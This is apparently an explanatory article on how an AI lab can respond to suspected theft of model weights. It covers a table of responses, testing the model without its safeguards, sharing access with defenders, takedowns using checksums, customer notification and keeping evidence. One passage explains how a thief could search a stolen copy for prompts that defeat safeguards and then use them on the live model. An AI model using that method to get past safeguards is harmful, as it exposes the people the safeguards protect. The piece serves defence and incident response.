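| Warn governments and exposed companies in confidence | Gives them time to prepare | Some embarrassment, and less attention next time |
| Help defenders use the model first | They can repair flaws before the thief finds them | More people with access |
| Strengthen the checks on the live service | Blocks attacks that the thief developed on the copy | More refusals of legitimate requests |
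| Look for copies on sale or online | May reveal the thief or limit the spread | A small continuing expense |
| Keep newer models away from the provider until it has closed the route | Protects the next model | Delay and lost computing capacity |

Testing comes first because the other actions depend on it. The lab's published safety results cover the model with its safeguards, which a thief can remove. The lab should test what the model can do without them, using machines that the intruder could not have reached.

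After the suspected theft of a model that finds software flaws, the most useful response may be to help defenders. CBS News reports that Anthropic had already given Mythos to selected companies so that they could strengthen their defences before attackers had a similar model. A lab could offer the same access sooner and to more companies. But the unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos through a contractor, so wider access can lead to another leak. This response also works only for harms that defenders can prevent in time. A company can fix a software flaw within days, but there may be no comparable fix if a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

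A thief with the weights can also use them to attack the lab's own service. They can try millions of prompts on the copy without anyone noticing, find some that defeat the safeguards, and use those on the live model. Checks that run outside the model, such as a separate filter on its replies, are harder to defeat this way because the thief may not have a copy of them.

If copies of the weights appear in public, the lab can ask hosting companies to remove them and give those companies checksums of its files so that they can find exact copies. Removals will not eliminate every copy or affect a thief who keeps the weights private, but they make the model harder for casual users to find.

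If the lab trained versions of the model on customers' data, it should separately tell those customers which versions the provider held and on which dates, even if it cannot say whether anyone took them. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so a stolen version may reveal a customer's confidential text.

The lab should also keep the exported logs, disk images and test results after it closes the investigation. Someone may later discover a new method of attack, seize an intruder's server or offer the weights for sale. The lab could then search the old records again and raise or lower the grade of its finding.
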